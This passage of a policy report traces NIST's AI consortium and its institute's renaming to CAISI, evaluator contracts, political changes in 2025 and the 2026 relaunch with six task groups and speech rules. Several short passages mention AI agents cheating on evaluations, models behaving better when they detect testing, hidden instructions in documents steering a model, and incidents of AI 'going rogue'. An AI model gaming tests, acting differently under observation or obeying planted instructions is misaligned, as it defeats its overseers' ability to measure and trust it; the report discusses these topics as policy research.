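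NIST also paid SecureBio, which required a procurement contract because the agency cannot pay a partner under a CRADA. In August 2025, NIST chose five organizations to develop tests of what AI models can do in chemistry and biology: Battelle, Deloitte, Frontier Design, SecureBio and Signature Science. NIST's *Develop Evaluations and Benchmarks for Assessing Chemical and Biological Capabilities* (2025) gives a total ceiling of $3 million and a first period of one year, which NIST could extend four times. These were ordering agreements, which set terms in advance without promising any work.

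Federal Compass' *Commerce Award* records that SecureBio received an order for about $332,000, dated 17 October 2025. That is more than all 290 consortium members together would have paid in annual fees.

The work was meant to support the institute's testing of models before deployment, according to the original request for bids, as copied in G2Xchange's *DEVELOP EVALUATIONS AND BENCHMARKS FOR ASSESSING CHEMICAL AND BIOLOGICAL CAPABILITIES*. Signature Science (2025) said that its services included laboratory studies of whether a model helps a novice work at an expert's level. But it is not clear that any contractor handled an unreleased model for CAISI, and contractors may only have supplied tests for government staff to run.

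There is less evidence about METR. NIST named it in the table but doesn't seem to have published the agreement, its date or its subject. METR lists its consortium membership and a partnership with the UK institute on its website, but no separate agreement with CAISI. The page still uses the consortium's old name, so it may be out of date.

METR's known access to unreleased models came from the developers. In a letter to the government in March 2025, METR said it had evaluated systems such as GPT-4.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in partnership with their developers, typically before release. SecureBio has done the same kind of work, and in one assessment it found that a pre-release version of a model scored higher on its virology test than any other model it had tested. Neither group appears to have needed CAISI's help to get this access.

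A direct agreement therefore probably gave these groups a private way to supply tests to the government and perhaps to get improved versions back. It may also have made them a little less dependent on the companies they test. Mueller and Donoughe report that SecureBio licenses its evaluations to several developers and has grants from the "Foundation Model Forum", which is almost certainly the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' association. METR says that donations fund it, but developers give it free use of their models. An evaluator in either position could lose income or access to models by publishing a harsh result, and income from a government contract reduces the pressure to avoid doing so.

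### Were they more useful as contractors than as members?

CAISI probably valued SecureBio for more than its consortium membership. NIST paid SecureBio for biological tests, and SecureBio briefed CAISI staff working on biological standards. No public record shows what it did in the consortium's working groups, if it took part in any. METR's place on a list of seven named partners suggests that CAISI valued it for more than its membership too, though it is hard to say for what without the text of the agreement.

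This does not show the same for the other catastrophic-risk groups, because NIST named only two of the eight, and the words "and more" could cover some of the others or none. There is some evidence from Europe that governments want their services. SecureBio (2026) reported that the European Commission had hired a team led by FAR AI to monitor chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks from AI. The team included SecureBio, SaferAI and the Centre for the Governance of AI, so four of the eight groups were working on the same contract.

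Contractors also have limited influence. A group that writes a biological benchmark helps decide what counts as a dangerous ability, but NIST chose the subject and decides what to do with the scores. The national security tests NIST described in March covered cyber, chemical and biological capabilities, with no separate category for loss of control. The closest topic on its slides was research into how AI agents cheat on evaluations.

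These relationships may still have started in the consortium. Five of the seven partners NIST named (METR, Scale AI, RAND, SecureBio and a group at the University of Illinois) had joined by launch day, and Carnegie Mellon is on NIST's current member list. Membership would have given their staff regular contact with the officials who later needed benchmarks. A small group might never have met those officials otherwise, and NIST would have had a chance to see whose work was good.

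But this pattern would appear even if the consortium had made no difference. Few organizations know how to test advanced models for dangerous capabilities, and many of them joined the consortium in 2024, so almost any evaluator CAISI picked later was likely to be a member already.

Some of CAISI's partners apparently worked with it without being consortium members. Neither OpenMined nor Signature Science is on the February 2024 membership list, and Battelle is not on the current one. NIST had advertised the biological work on the government's contracting website, where companies outside the consortium could find it. Any of the three may have been a member at another time, but their absence from these lists makes it unlikely that NIST required membership.

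Nobody involved seems to have said publicly that the consortium led to a direct agreement. Scale AI did not mention such a link when announcing its agreement with the institute, nor did Mueller and Donoughe in their review of SecureBio's year. The consortium may still have helped with introductions, since organizations rarely say in press releases how they met.

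## How the consortium changed and fell quiet in 2025

When the consortium's members met in December 2024 to plan the next year's work, Donald Trump had won the presidency and promised to repeal the executive order behind most of that work. In their 2024 platform, Republicans accused Biden of using the order to impose "radical left-wing ideas" on AI and called for development "rooted in free speech and human flourishing" instead (quoted in The National, 2026).

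NIST itself had supporters in both parties. In Bloomberg Government's *Government AI Hub With Bipartisan Backers Braces for Trump* (2024), Mike Rounds, a Republican who helped lead the Senate's AI caucus, suggested that NIST might be one of the more efficient ways to provide technical services to the government. Groups representing Meta, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI were asking Congress to make the AI Safety Institute permanent. But Ted Cruz, the incoming chairman of the Senate commerce committee, was a vocal critic of Biden's order.

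Dean Ball, a research fellow at the Mercatus Center, wrote that many Republicans saw the AI safety movement as "a progressive cultural cause" or an attempt at censorship by big technology companies. He also thought a Republican administration would find it easier than a Democratic one to do focused work on major AI risks. Both remarks turned out to describe 2025 fairly well.

### The order of January

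Trump revoked Biden's order within three days of taking office. On 23 January he signed a replacement, Executive Order 14179, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025). He made it US policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" and called for AI systems "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas". The only term he defined was artificial intelligence, which left ideological bias undefined.

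Section 5 mattered most for NIST. In it, Trump told his advisers on science, AI and national security to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order and identify anything that might conflict with the new policy. Agency heads then had to suspend, revise or rescind those actions where the law allowed. Trump also gave the advisers 180 days to write an AI action plan.

Trump did not mention NIST, the institute or the consortium. Revoking Biden's order cancelled the assignments that the working groups had been helping with, but the members still had their contracts, which were based on a much older law. The institute also survived. Meyer (2025) pointed out in *AI safety advocates slam Trump administration's reported targeting of standards agency* that rescinding the order did not undo its creation. NIST therefore began the year with about 290 contracted partners and no presidential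 instructions about them.

### The staff cuts

NIST also lost its director, Laurie Locascio, who left at the start of the year to run the American National Standards Institute. Elizabeth Kelly, who led the AI Safety Institute, announced in early February that she was leaving too. The institute's staff were not invited to that month's AI summit in Paris. Vice President JD Vance said there that the future of AI would not be "won by hand-wringing about safety", according to Axios' *How AI safety is dying in government* (2025).

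On 19 February, Axios and Bloomberg reported that the administration was about to fire as many as 500 of NIST's employees. The cuts targeted probationary employees, who are usually in their first year and are much easier to fire than other civil servants. The Foundation for American Innovation's *On the US AI Safety Institute* (2025) explains that probationary status does not reflect performance and can also apply to people who have changed agencies or been promoted. Most of the institute's staff were on probation because it was so new, so a cut of about 15% of NIST's staff could have removed most of the institute's.

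Jason Green-Lowe of the Center for AI Policy told Meyer that the savings would be "trivial" and the harm to national security "immense". Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, called cuts at NIST "a gift to China". Howard Lutnick, the new commerce secretary, had praised NIST's AI scientists at his confirmation hearing three weeks earlier and said he wanted the world to follow American standards.

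Biometric Update's *As Trump's AI deregulation, job cuts sink in, industry gets spooked* gave a more exact figure of 497 planned layoffs, including 74 postdoctoral researchers, but none of these reports shows how many people the institute actually lost.

The institute had lost its director, and most of its remaining staff had reason to think they were about to lose their jobs. That alone might explain why nobody was organizing consortium meetings that spring. Meyer thought the institute was "effectively done for", but it was still testing models more than a year later.

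### The revised contract of March

In early March, NIST sent members an updated CRADA. According to Biometric Update, NIST told its partners to remove all references to "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from their objectives. In the previous version, NIST had strongly encouraged technical work on finding and correcting discriminatory behaviour in AI models, particularly when related to gender, race, age and economic inequality.

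WIRED reported that NIST had removed the phrases from the skills it expected of members, cut work on labelling content and tracing its origin, and asked for a reduction in "ideological bias".

Removing "AI safety" from a list of skills does not change much by itself. Someone who knows how to test whether a model can help make a pathogen has the same skill under any other name, and NIST's staff could go on using it. It is more serious to remove a task. One of the consortium's five working groups dealt with synthetic content, and if WIRED was right, the revision removed much of that group's purpose. The revision also removed both the word "fairness" and the work on it.

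The request about ideological bias is hard to judge without knowing how NIST meant to apply it. Researchers can measure some political bias in a fairly neutral way, for example by asking a model the same question about politicians from each party and comparing the answers. But suppose a model ranks job applicants lower if they have names common among Black Americans, and its developer corrects this. One official might call that removing a bias and another might call it engineering a social agenda, and Trump's order gave members no guidance on the question.

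NIST does not seem to have published the revised contract, so the public has to rely on press accounts. Biometric Update did not quote the contract at length, and parts of its article seem to date from February, since it describes Kelly as leaving "earlier this month". *Trump's US AI priorities highlight messy interplay of science, politics* (Whitford, 2025) lends some support, reporting in April that the directive on ideological bias had "begun to reach government scientists and their public partners". It is safe to say that NIST changed the contract in this direction, but the exact wording is less certain.

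NIST didn't apply the change consistently either. It updated the consortium's FAQs on 5 June, three months after it had reportedly struck "responsible AI" from the contract, but they still described the goal as a measurement science for "trustworthy and responsible AI". This was probably an oversight, since an FAQ page that few people read would be an odd place for staff to quietly resist the new policy.

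### How the members reacted

No member seems to have announced that it refused to sign the revised contract or left the consortium over it. The closest thing to a public protest came from Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, a consortium member, who called the administration's policy a "witch hunt in academia", according to Biometric Update. But he was criticizing the treatment of scientists in general, and there is no sign he was speaking about the contract or for Meta.

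The members' silence is weak evidence that they agreed with the change. Universities depend on federal grants, and companies had little to gain from arguing publicly with a new administration over a voluntary research group. A member that objected could also have left the contract unsigned and said nothing. NIST continued to report more than 290 members, which makes a mass departure unlikely, though the figure may have been out of date.

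Members had another reason to be careful about what they put in writing. In March 2025, Alliance Defending Freedom (2025), a conservative legal group, filed a Freedom of Information Act request for messages between the institute's staff and anyone who worked for a consortium member. The request covered messages containing terms such as "misinformation", "disinformation" and "harmful bias", as well as words beginning with "homogeniz", probably because NIST's Generative AI Profile treats harmful bias and homogenization as a single risk. A university researcher who had emailed NIST in 2024 about biased hiring software could now expect a political opponent to read the email.

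Neither NIST nor the administration seems to have publicly defended the contract changes, though Lutnick defended the general policy in June, when he renamed the institute.

### The institute becomes CAISI

On 3 June the Department of Commerce (2025) announced that the AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and called the new center "Pro-Innovation, Pro-Science" in the title of its statement. According to CIO Dive, Lutnick complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" and promised that these standards would no longer limit innovators. The complaint was strange because the institute had no power to regulate or censor anybody.

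The institute's mission changed less than the rhetoric around it. CAISI would concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025). The institute had already prioritized capabilities in these areas under Biden. Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025) reported that CAISI would focus more on the potential of commercial AI while continuing to work on safety and vulnerabilities.

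Lutnick also gave CAISI tasks concerned with competition with other countries: looking for "malign foreign influence" from the use of adversaries' AI systems, protecting American companies from what the administration considered unnecessary foreign regulation, and securing US dominance of international AI standards. Tech Policy Press' *Shaping AI Standards to Protect America's Most Vulnerable Tech Innovators* described this as a shift from collaboration to "capture", though it conceded that the old institute had also been a way for the United States to assert itself.

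Other outsiders were calmer. Carvao (2025) wrote that the administration had kept its commitment to AI standards but moved the emphasis "from safety to secure innovation". Americans for Responsible Innovation, whose president had been alarmed in February, welcomed "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name" in a post by MacKenzie, *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. Reports over the winter had said the institute was about to disappear, so a new name probably looked like a good result.

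The word "demonstrable" could exclude many risks. Evaluators can show that a model finds software flaws by giving it flawed software, but they would have more trouble demonstrating that a future model might escape its operators' control. METR, Apollo Research and Redwood Research therefore had reason to worry about the word. But NIST had already left loss of control out of its main guidance before Trump took office.

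The renaming left the consortium with the name of an institute that no longer existed. That same month, NIST's fact sheet *Advancing Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2025) called it "an AI R&D consortium with over 290 members" instead, while the FAQs kept the full old name.

### What the AI Action Plan asked for

On 23 July 2025, the White House released the action plan that Trump had ordered. It recommended that the government convene "the NIST AI Consortium", a name NIST officially adopted ten months later. According to the passage NIST quoted in slides for its advisory committee in March 2026, the consortium was to help establish a new measurement science, with techniques and metrics "to promote the development of AI".

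Most of the sentence came from NIST's November 2023 notice, but the White House dropped the part about the responsible use of safe and trustworthy AI. The methods could still be much the same, because a benchmark for biological misuse works the same way whether its sponsor wants safe AI or more AI. But the sponsor's purpose affects which benchmarks get built first.

The recommendation appeared alongside guidelines for agencies that want to test their own AI, in a section on building what IAPP's *White House unveils AI Action Plan* called an "evaluations ecosystem". Elsewhere in the plan, the White House asked for national security evaluations of AI models and for studies of whether Chinese models repeat Communist Party talking points. It also told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from the AI Risk Management Framework.

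Six months after the consortium lost its original assignments, the White House gave it a new one.

### Whether the consortium met

There is no public sign that the consortium held a meeting or produced anything between its December 2024 plenary and the May 2026 announcement, which FedScoop called "the first news about the consortium in some time". Smaller groups may have kept meeting privately, but nobody seems to have reported it. A planned programme of work would probably have left some trace on NIST's website or the members' pages.

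NIST hardly updated the consortium's web pages. In November 2025 it still wrote on the main page that the consortium had "more than 200 organizations" and would support the AI Safety Institute, which had been renamed five months earlier. In the FAQs, it still described the consortium as "not presently open to new letters of interest", though NIST had expected to reopen applications that year.

NIST's later wording also suggests a long pause. In March 2026, eight months after the Action Plan, it listed a "re-envisioned" consortium among the things it still had to produce. In July 2026, NIST wrote that it expected activities to "resume in earnest" that August, so there may have been a little activity before then. If regular work restarted in August, the members had gone about 20 months without it.

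NIST kept asking outsiders for advice during this time. According to its March 2026 slides, it received about 400 responses to a request for information on the security of AI agents, held a workshop on the tools that agents use, and had more than 1,700 people register for a webinar on AI standards. It also published outlines of two "zero drafts", early texts that NIST prepares for private standards bodies to develop. One was about testing AI systems and the other about documenting data and models. These subjects suited the consortium, and the new task groups would later take them up, but NIST asked the general public for comments on the outlines instead.

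A public request for comments is easier to organize than a consortium because NIST needs no contract with the people who reply. Anyone can take part, including organizations that missed the consortium's January 2024 deadline. But NIST cannot easily use such a request to run joint experiments or have outside experts work together for months, which was the main reason to have a consortium.

Some work from 2024 may remain unpublished. NIST reportedly withheld some of its AI documents around the change of administration, but it is unclear whether consortium members contributed to any of them. NIST's guideline on misuse, NIST AI 800-1, apparently remained a draft.

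The Action Plan's recommendation progressed more slowly than the rest of CAISI's work. The Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026), an audit covering the period up to 27 August 2026, did not discuss the consortium. It credited CAISI with publishing evaluations of the Chinese models DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, and a preliminary assessment with the UK of the cyber capabilities of a third, Kimi K3. The center found some progress on most of the plan's 103 recommendations but could not verify 33 of them from public sources.

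### An end to safety work, or a narrower version of it?

One reading of 2025 is that the administration set out to end the government's work on AI safety. Vance mocked the subject in Paris, NIST deleted "AI safety" from the consortium members' contract, and Lutnick removed "Safety" from the institute's name. The planned firings could have ended the institute. The events of the first three months of the year gave good grounds for this view.

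The other reading is that the administration disliked the phrase and some of the subjects it covered, but wanted to keep the work on national security. The later record fits this better:

| Subject | Before 2025 | From 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber, biological and chemical misuse | A priority for the institute's tests | Named in CAISI's mission, and tests continued |
| Influence through foreign AI models | Not a main theme of NIST's guidance | Added to the mission, with published tests of Chinese models |
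| Discrimination | Covered in NIST's guidance and encouraged in the members' contract | Reportedly cut from the contract |
| Misinformation | Covered in the Risk Management Framework | White House told NIST to remove the references |
| Loss of control | Left out of the main guidance | No separate category among the tests NIST described |

The administration probably did not want to abolish safety testing, since it paid SecureBio for biological tests in October 2025 and signed testing agreements with three more developers in May 2026. But the cuts to fairness and misinformation work were deliberate. Trump's order and the Action Plan both show that the White House objected to how the previous administration had handled these subjects.

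With the change, the catastrophic-risk organizations lost a forum with NIST's scientists and the developers' engineers, and probably some sympathetic officials. A narrow focus on weapons and hacking also leaves out dangers that do not begin with a malicious user. But the groups that worked on discrimination lost more, because the government no longer wanted much of what they had come to offer.

Neither reading explains the consortium's silence very well. Its Chemical and Biological Security Task Group worked on the kind of risk that Lutnick promised to keep studying, yet it stopped with everything else and NIST had to restart it in 2026, so hostility to the subject can't be the reason. The lack of leaders, the threatened layoffs and the long wait for a new assignment are more likely causes of the early silence, but they don't explain why NIST took another ten months after the Action Plan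 to relaunch the consortium.

NIST may also have had other priorities. In June 2025, it listed ways it "has aligned" with the administration, including new accelerators for AI and quantum technology and a draft plan to reorganize the agency (NIST, 2025). And CAISI could get much of what it needed through its separate agreements and contracts, but civil rights groups had no obvious alternative to the consortium. NIST named none of them among CAISI's partners in March 2026, so while the consortium was idle they mostly had to rely on public comment forms open to anyone.

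## The NIST AI Consortium since May 2026

On 29 May 2026, NIST ended the consortium's long silence with a Federal Register notice (91 FR 32007) that renamed the group the NIST Artificial Intelligence Consortium, revised its research scope and invited new organizations to apply. NIST had apparently been preparing for more than five months, because it created the application page on 19 December 2025.

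In 2023 the consortium was supposed to promote the development and responsible use of "safe and trustworthy AI". In the new notice, NIST (2026) mentioned only promoting "the development and use of AI". It tied the change to Trump's order of January 2025, the AI Action Plan and the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020.

By 2026, NIST's emphasis had moved toward innovation. In its 2023 notice, NIST gave four reasons for expanding its work on AI measurement: managing the broad risks of AI, helping to protect "the public and our planet", reducing market uncertainty, and encouraging "even more extraordinary" innovations. In the 2026 announcement, its deputy director, Craig Burkhardt, reused most of the sentence that listed these reasons but kept only the one about innovation.

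NIST said that some of the old work would continue. It also wanted the consortium to help build an "AI evaluation ecosystem", invest in AI-enabled science and promote the use of American AI. Promoting American AI can conflict with measuring its faults. If a test shows that an American model readily helps people make a nerve agent, publishing the result might be good science but hurt sales. NIST would not necessarily hide such a result, since credible tests can also help American companies win customers abroad. But a company that wanted to avoid an embarrassing test could now cite the consortium's goal of promoting American AI.

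FedScoop described the renaming as part of a trend away from safety. The new statement of purpose supports that description, though NIST also restarted the consortium's group on chemical and biological security.

### Applying, and staying in

NIST now accepts letters of interest at any time and expects to review them about twice a year. An organization that just misses a review could wait six months, whereas those that missed the January 2024 deadline had waited more than two years. NIST encourages foreign organizations to apply. It doesn't explain in its FAQs what it checks when screening applicants.

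NIST wrote in the notice that existing members "may be asked to sign amendments" to their contracts, but wrote in the announcement that they "must sign". Signing is probably mandatory, since NIST later sent draft amendments to all the original members whose contracts were still active. A member that refuses presumably loses its place, because NIST would otherwise have to run the consortium under two sets of rules.

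Members must name all their participants, including people who help with the research without ever dealing with NIST or another member. NIST said in July that it would not add new team members, or let them take part, until it had finished the current round of amendments. A non-profit that loses its only biologist might therefore miss several months of meetings, whereas a large company can name a dozen people at the start and hardly notice if one leaves.

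NIST may also set up separate groups for research related to national security, according to PolicyRisk's *NIST Rebrands AI Safety Group and Opens Doors Wider* (2026), a summary of the notice. NIST alone would choose which members take part, and they would have to meet extra security requirements. It planned to settle the rules for classified work after the launch.

These groups could greatly help a few of the catastrophic-risk organizations. SecureBio already makes biological tests for NIST and would be an obvious candidate. Apollo Research and the Centre for the Governance of AI are British and SaferAI is French, so they might struggle to join any classified group. If the most important biological work moves into such groups, membership of the ordinary consortium will be worth less to the members outside them. There is no public sign yet that NIST has set one up.

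PolicyRisk also advertised "no cost to join", but the original contract set an annual fee of $1,000. It is unclear whether NIST has dropped the fee or PolicyRisk overlooked it.

### The six task groups

NIST replaced the five working groups of 2024 with six task groups. It described each in a sentence or two, without naming leaders or members or setting deadlines.

The first on the list is the AI Testing, Evaluation, Verification and Validation (TEVV) Zero Draft Task Group. NIST wants it to give people tools to check whether an AI system meets its design requirements and is good enough for its intended use. A system can pass one of these checks and fail the other. For example, a program that reads X-rays could meet a hospital's requirement of 95% accuracy on a standard set of images but still be unsafe to use there if the hospital's machines produce blurrier pictures.

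The group should produce a zero draft for private standards bodies to develop into a standard. NIST calls these drafts "stakeholder-driven", which suggests that members will have a real part in writing them. That could give members more influence than they had in 2024, when NIST's staff and public volunteers did much of the drafting. But the private bodies can rewrite the text, and large companies can afford to send people to those bodies' meetings too.

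The Annotation for AI Risks & Validity Task Group will support a tool kit for Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA), a NIST programme. Annotation normally means labelling examples so that researchers can count and compare them. People might read a thousand chatbot conversations and mark those in which the chatbot gave dangerous medical advice. If two readers often disagree about what counts as dangerous, the total means little. Consistent labels can still measure the wrong thing, which is a problem of validity. For example, a chatbot might be rated dangerous for naming a chemical found in any textbook.

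The AI Evaluation and Measurement Methods Task Group has the broadest assignment, which is to identify and prioritize gaps, barriers and open questions in the science of evaluating AI. It will probably produce a research agenda rather than a test anyone can run. Because NIST wants to hear from different kinds of organizations and sectors, this is also the task group where a bank, a university and a safety organization are most likely to disagree about priorities.

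BENGAL stands for Bias Effects and Notable Generative AI Limitations. In this group, NIST will work with the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies. They want to find ways to deal with misinformation, leaks of sensitive information, faulty reasoning and attacks on models, so that intelligence analysts can use large language models with confidence. For example, a model asked to summarize intercepted documents might invent a meeting or follow an instruction that an enemy hid in one of them.

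The word "misinformation" is surprising here because the Action Plan told NIST to remove references to it from the AI Risk Management Framework, but its use doesn't necessarily conflict with that instruction. BENGAL seems to deal with false information that misleads government analysts, whereas the administration objected to the government policing what the public reads. The group's name also still includes "bias", but discrimination is not among the four problems NIST listed.

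The AI Documentation Cards Task Group will write standard templates for describing datasets, models, whole AI systems and the tests run on them. The idea resembles the reporting template that members presented in December 2024, though NIST has not connected the two. A good card would let a buyer see what data a developer used and what it did and did not test for. Nothing in NIST's description indicates that developers would have to fill in the cards or that anyone would check them.

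The last group, the restarted Chemical and Biological Security Task Group, will "share insights" on new approaches to measurement and evaluation in those fields. That is vaguer than a promise of templates or draft standards, and NIST named no product that outsiders should expect. The need to keep biological tests secret may explain this, but the group could also "share insights" by holding meetings without producing anything.

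### How much of this concerns catastrophic risk

Only the chemical and biological group is plainly about catastrophic risk, but the evaluation methods group could become almost as important. Apollo Research might ask it to consider models that behave better when they can tell they are being tested, which would make many other tests unreliable. METR might want better ways to measure how much an AI agent can do on its own. NIST's description neither rules out these subjects nor commits the group to them.

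The other four groups matter less directly. A testing standard could include checks for dangerous abilities, and a documentation card could have a line for biological data in the training set, but someone in the group would have to push for either addition. BENGAL's work on attacks may help defenders generally, though its stated customers are intelligence analysts.

None of the six groups is specifically about models escaping human control. Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* mentioned numerous security incidents in 2026 "involving AI going rogue", so the subject had become less speculative than when NIST removed it from the Generative AI Profile in 2024. NIST could still add a group, and said in July that it expected many chances to broaden the work.

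PolicyRisk listed 13 areas in which the consortium may work, and most do not match any of the task groups. They include health care, energy, agriculture and forensic science, along with cybersecurity, high-security data centres and monitoring of AI systems after release. Secure data centres matter for catastrophic risk because they make it harder to steal a model's weights. The list also includes authenticating digital content, one of the subjects NIST reportedly cut from the members' contract in March 2025.

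### What expertise NIST asks for

In 2023 NIST listed 17 kinds of expertise that members could bring. Its application page, as updated on 20 October 2026, lists 11, ten of which correspond to items on the old list.

| 2023 | October 2026 |
|---|---|
| Data and data documentation | Unchanged |
| Test, evaluation, validation and verification methodologies | Unchanged |
| Workforce skills | Unchanged |
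| Psychometrics | Unchanged |
| Economic analysis | Unchanged |
| AI metrology | Super intelligence metrology |
| AI governance | Super intelligence governance |
| AI system design and development | Super intelligence system design and development |
| AI system deployment | Super intelligence system deployment |
| AI explainability and interpretability | Super intelligence explainability and interpretability |
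| AI safety | Dropped |
| Trustworthy AI | Dropped |
| Responsible AI | Dropped |
| AI red teaming | Dropped |
| Human-AI teaming and interaction | Dropped |
| Socio-technical methodologies | Dropped |
| AI fairness | Dropped |
| Not listed | Super intelligence security vulnerabilities |

The safety groups lost a label, but they could still apply to join. METR could apply as an expert in testing, and FAR AI could offer interpretability, as it did in 2024. The new item on security vulnerabilities covers part of what the old one on red-teaming did, since red-teamers look for those vulnerabilities among other things. It does not obviously cover a model that gives dangerous advice to an ordinary user who simply asks for it.

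The change is more serious for groups that work on discrimination or the social effects of AI. The list no longer includes fairness, the natural entry for the National Fair Housing Alliance, or the sociotechnical expertise that Data & Society urged on NIST in 2024. These groups could still describe themselves as experts in governance, data or testing, but applicants have to guess whether NIST wants to hear about biased mortgage software under any heading.

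The rest of the page changed in the same direction. NIST used to ask for models, data and products that would help make AI safe and trustworthy "through the AI risk management framework". It now asks for ones that help people develop "super intelligence systems", and doesn't mention the framework in that request. It also dropped the 2023 notice's special attention to the most capable foundation models.

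The comparison covers only the start and end of the period, so it doesn't show when each item was removed. Safety, responsible AI and fairness had reportedly been removed from the members' contract by March 2025, but the other four items may have been removed at the same time or at any point up to October 2026.

### Why NIST writes "super intelligence"

NIST writes on the new application page that it wants techniques and metrics "to promote the development of super intelligence (SI)". Readers who know the AI safety literature could easily misunderstand this, because researchers normally use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical AI that far exceeds people at practically every mental task. Some catastrophic-risk organizations exist largely because they fear that someone will build one.

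NIST almost certainly uses "super intelligence" to mean ordinary AI. On 29 September 2026, Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" and "AI" with "super intelligence" and "SI" in their websites, reports and other official communications. According to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*, the new term under the order covers the same technologies as the existing legal definition of AI, which could include spam filters.

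Trump had objected to the word "artificial", saying it makes the technology "sound fake". Under his order, as quoted by Tom's Hardware, the executive branch "will not acknowledge the usage" of the old terms in any applicable setting.

NIST modified its main page on AI, *Super intelligence* (2017), the day after Trump signed the order. The page still links to the AI Risk Management Framework under its old name. The application form also still uses the old term, in a question about what "AI expertise" an organization will bring, a few lines below the list of super intelligence skills. Most likely, somebody replaced the words and missed a few.

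The new vocabulary doesn't show that the consortium has taken up a new research subject, because an expert in "super intelligence metrology" does the same work that an expert in AI metrology did in September.

The term could still cause trouble, because staff who want to write about AI that actually exceeds human abilities now need another word for it, and a foreign partner may not know which meaning NIST intends. Terrill (2026) reported in *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon* that some experts consider the term more aspirational than accurate. MeriTalk reported that Trump gave his science adviser 60 days to propose a definition for Congress to enact, and the adviser could suggest a narrower one.

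### What members may say in public

The 2026 contract amendment allows members to make only one prescribed public statement about the consortium. NIST published the statement in its FAQs but does not seem to have published the amendment. Members may say that they are working with NIST in the consortium to establish a new measurement science meant to promote "innovative and secure development and use of AI". The statement also includes a disclaimer that NIST does not evaluate commercial products in the consortium or endorse any product or service, and it refers readers to the two Federal Register notices.

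NIST told members to make no further statements and warned of "appropriate action" against those that did, without specifying the action. Members may repost NIST's own announcements on social media. They should send NIST drafts of anything like an opinion article, and the consortium's staff and the press office will "review and clear the request". The FAQs give no time limit for the review, no grounds for refusal and no way to appeal.

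Some of these restrictions have a reasonable purpose. A company that sells AI testing would want to tell customers that it helps NIST write the tests, and some customers would take that as an endorsement. The FAQ answers a question about LinkedIn posts, where people tend to make such claims. But NIST could have prevented false endorsements by requiring the disclaimer and letting members say the rest in their own words.

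The rule's scope is less clear. NIST introduces the prescribed statement as a limit on what members say "about the Consortium". On that reading, the Center for AI Safety could still warn about AI disasters, and the Electronic Privacy Information Center could attack the administration's AI policy, as long as neither mentioned the consortium. But the question about opinion articles refers to any "external piece" without specifying a subject, so read literally, it could cover everything a member publishes.

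The narrow reading is much more plausible. The members include Google, Microsoft and dozens of universities, which publish on AI every day, and NIST's press office could not clear everything they publish. A rule that broad would probably also conflict with the First Amendment, because NIST is a government agency. NIST could remove the doubt by adding a few words to its FAQs.

Even the narrow rule could make some criticism difficult. Suppose NIST publishes a draft testing standard that leaves out deceptive behaviour. Apollo Research could presumably criticize the draft like any other reader. But unless NIST cleared the article, it could not add what only participants would know, that its staff had raised the problem in the task group and developers had argued against them.

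Critics are also likely to be more cautious than the contract requires. A ten-person group that values its access to NIST's scientists may hold back criticism that the contract might allow. A large company faces the same rule but loses less by keeping quiet, since it can raise its objections with officials in private. Civil rights groups and advocacy groups such as the Center for AI Safety depend more on the press.

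Much of what the public knows about the consortium's first year came from statements that would now need clearance, such as BABL AI's account of the December plenary. If GovAI signs the amendment, it should follow NIST's wording even in passing mentions of its membership, like the one in its researchers' comments on the Generative AI Profile.

The rule also covers what members receive. A member that has signed apparently cannot share the list of activities that NIST promises its members unless NIST has already published it.

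### Since August 2026

NIST did not create the FAQs forecasting an August restart until 29 July. Some members were then still correcting misspelled names in their draft amendments or waiting to receive the correct drafts, so a slow start would not have been surprising.

There is no public sign of a consortium meeting since then, and NIST does not seem to have published a list of the organizations it has admitted under the new call. This is fairly weak evidence that nothing has happened, because the groups could be meeting by video every week and members would have to ask NIST before saying so. The lack of public reports in 2025 was stronger evidence of inactivity, because members were apparently still free to report meetings then.

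The speech rule also makes it harder to tell who stayed. A safety group that signed the amendment can say so only in the prescribed words, and a group that declined may keep quiet to avoid a dispute with NIST. METR's website still uses the consortium's old name, which doesn't show whether METR stayed.

NIST was still accepting applications to the consortium in October, and it has government approval to use the application form until 30 September 2029. Some of the consortium's web page looks neglected, though. In October it still carried a notice that the first review of applicants "will begin in June 2026".

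The testing and documentation groups should provide the clearest evidence of progress, because their work is useful only if they release it. Zero drafts have to reach the standards bodies, and developers need access to the documentation templates. The chemical and biological group, by contrast, could work productively for years without publishing anything.
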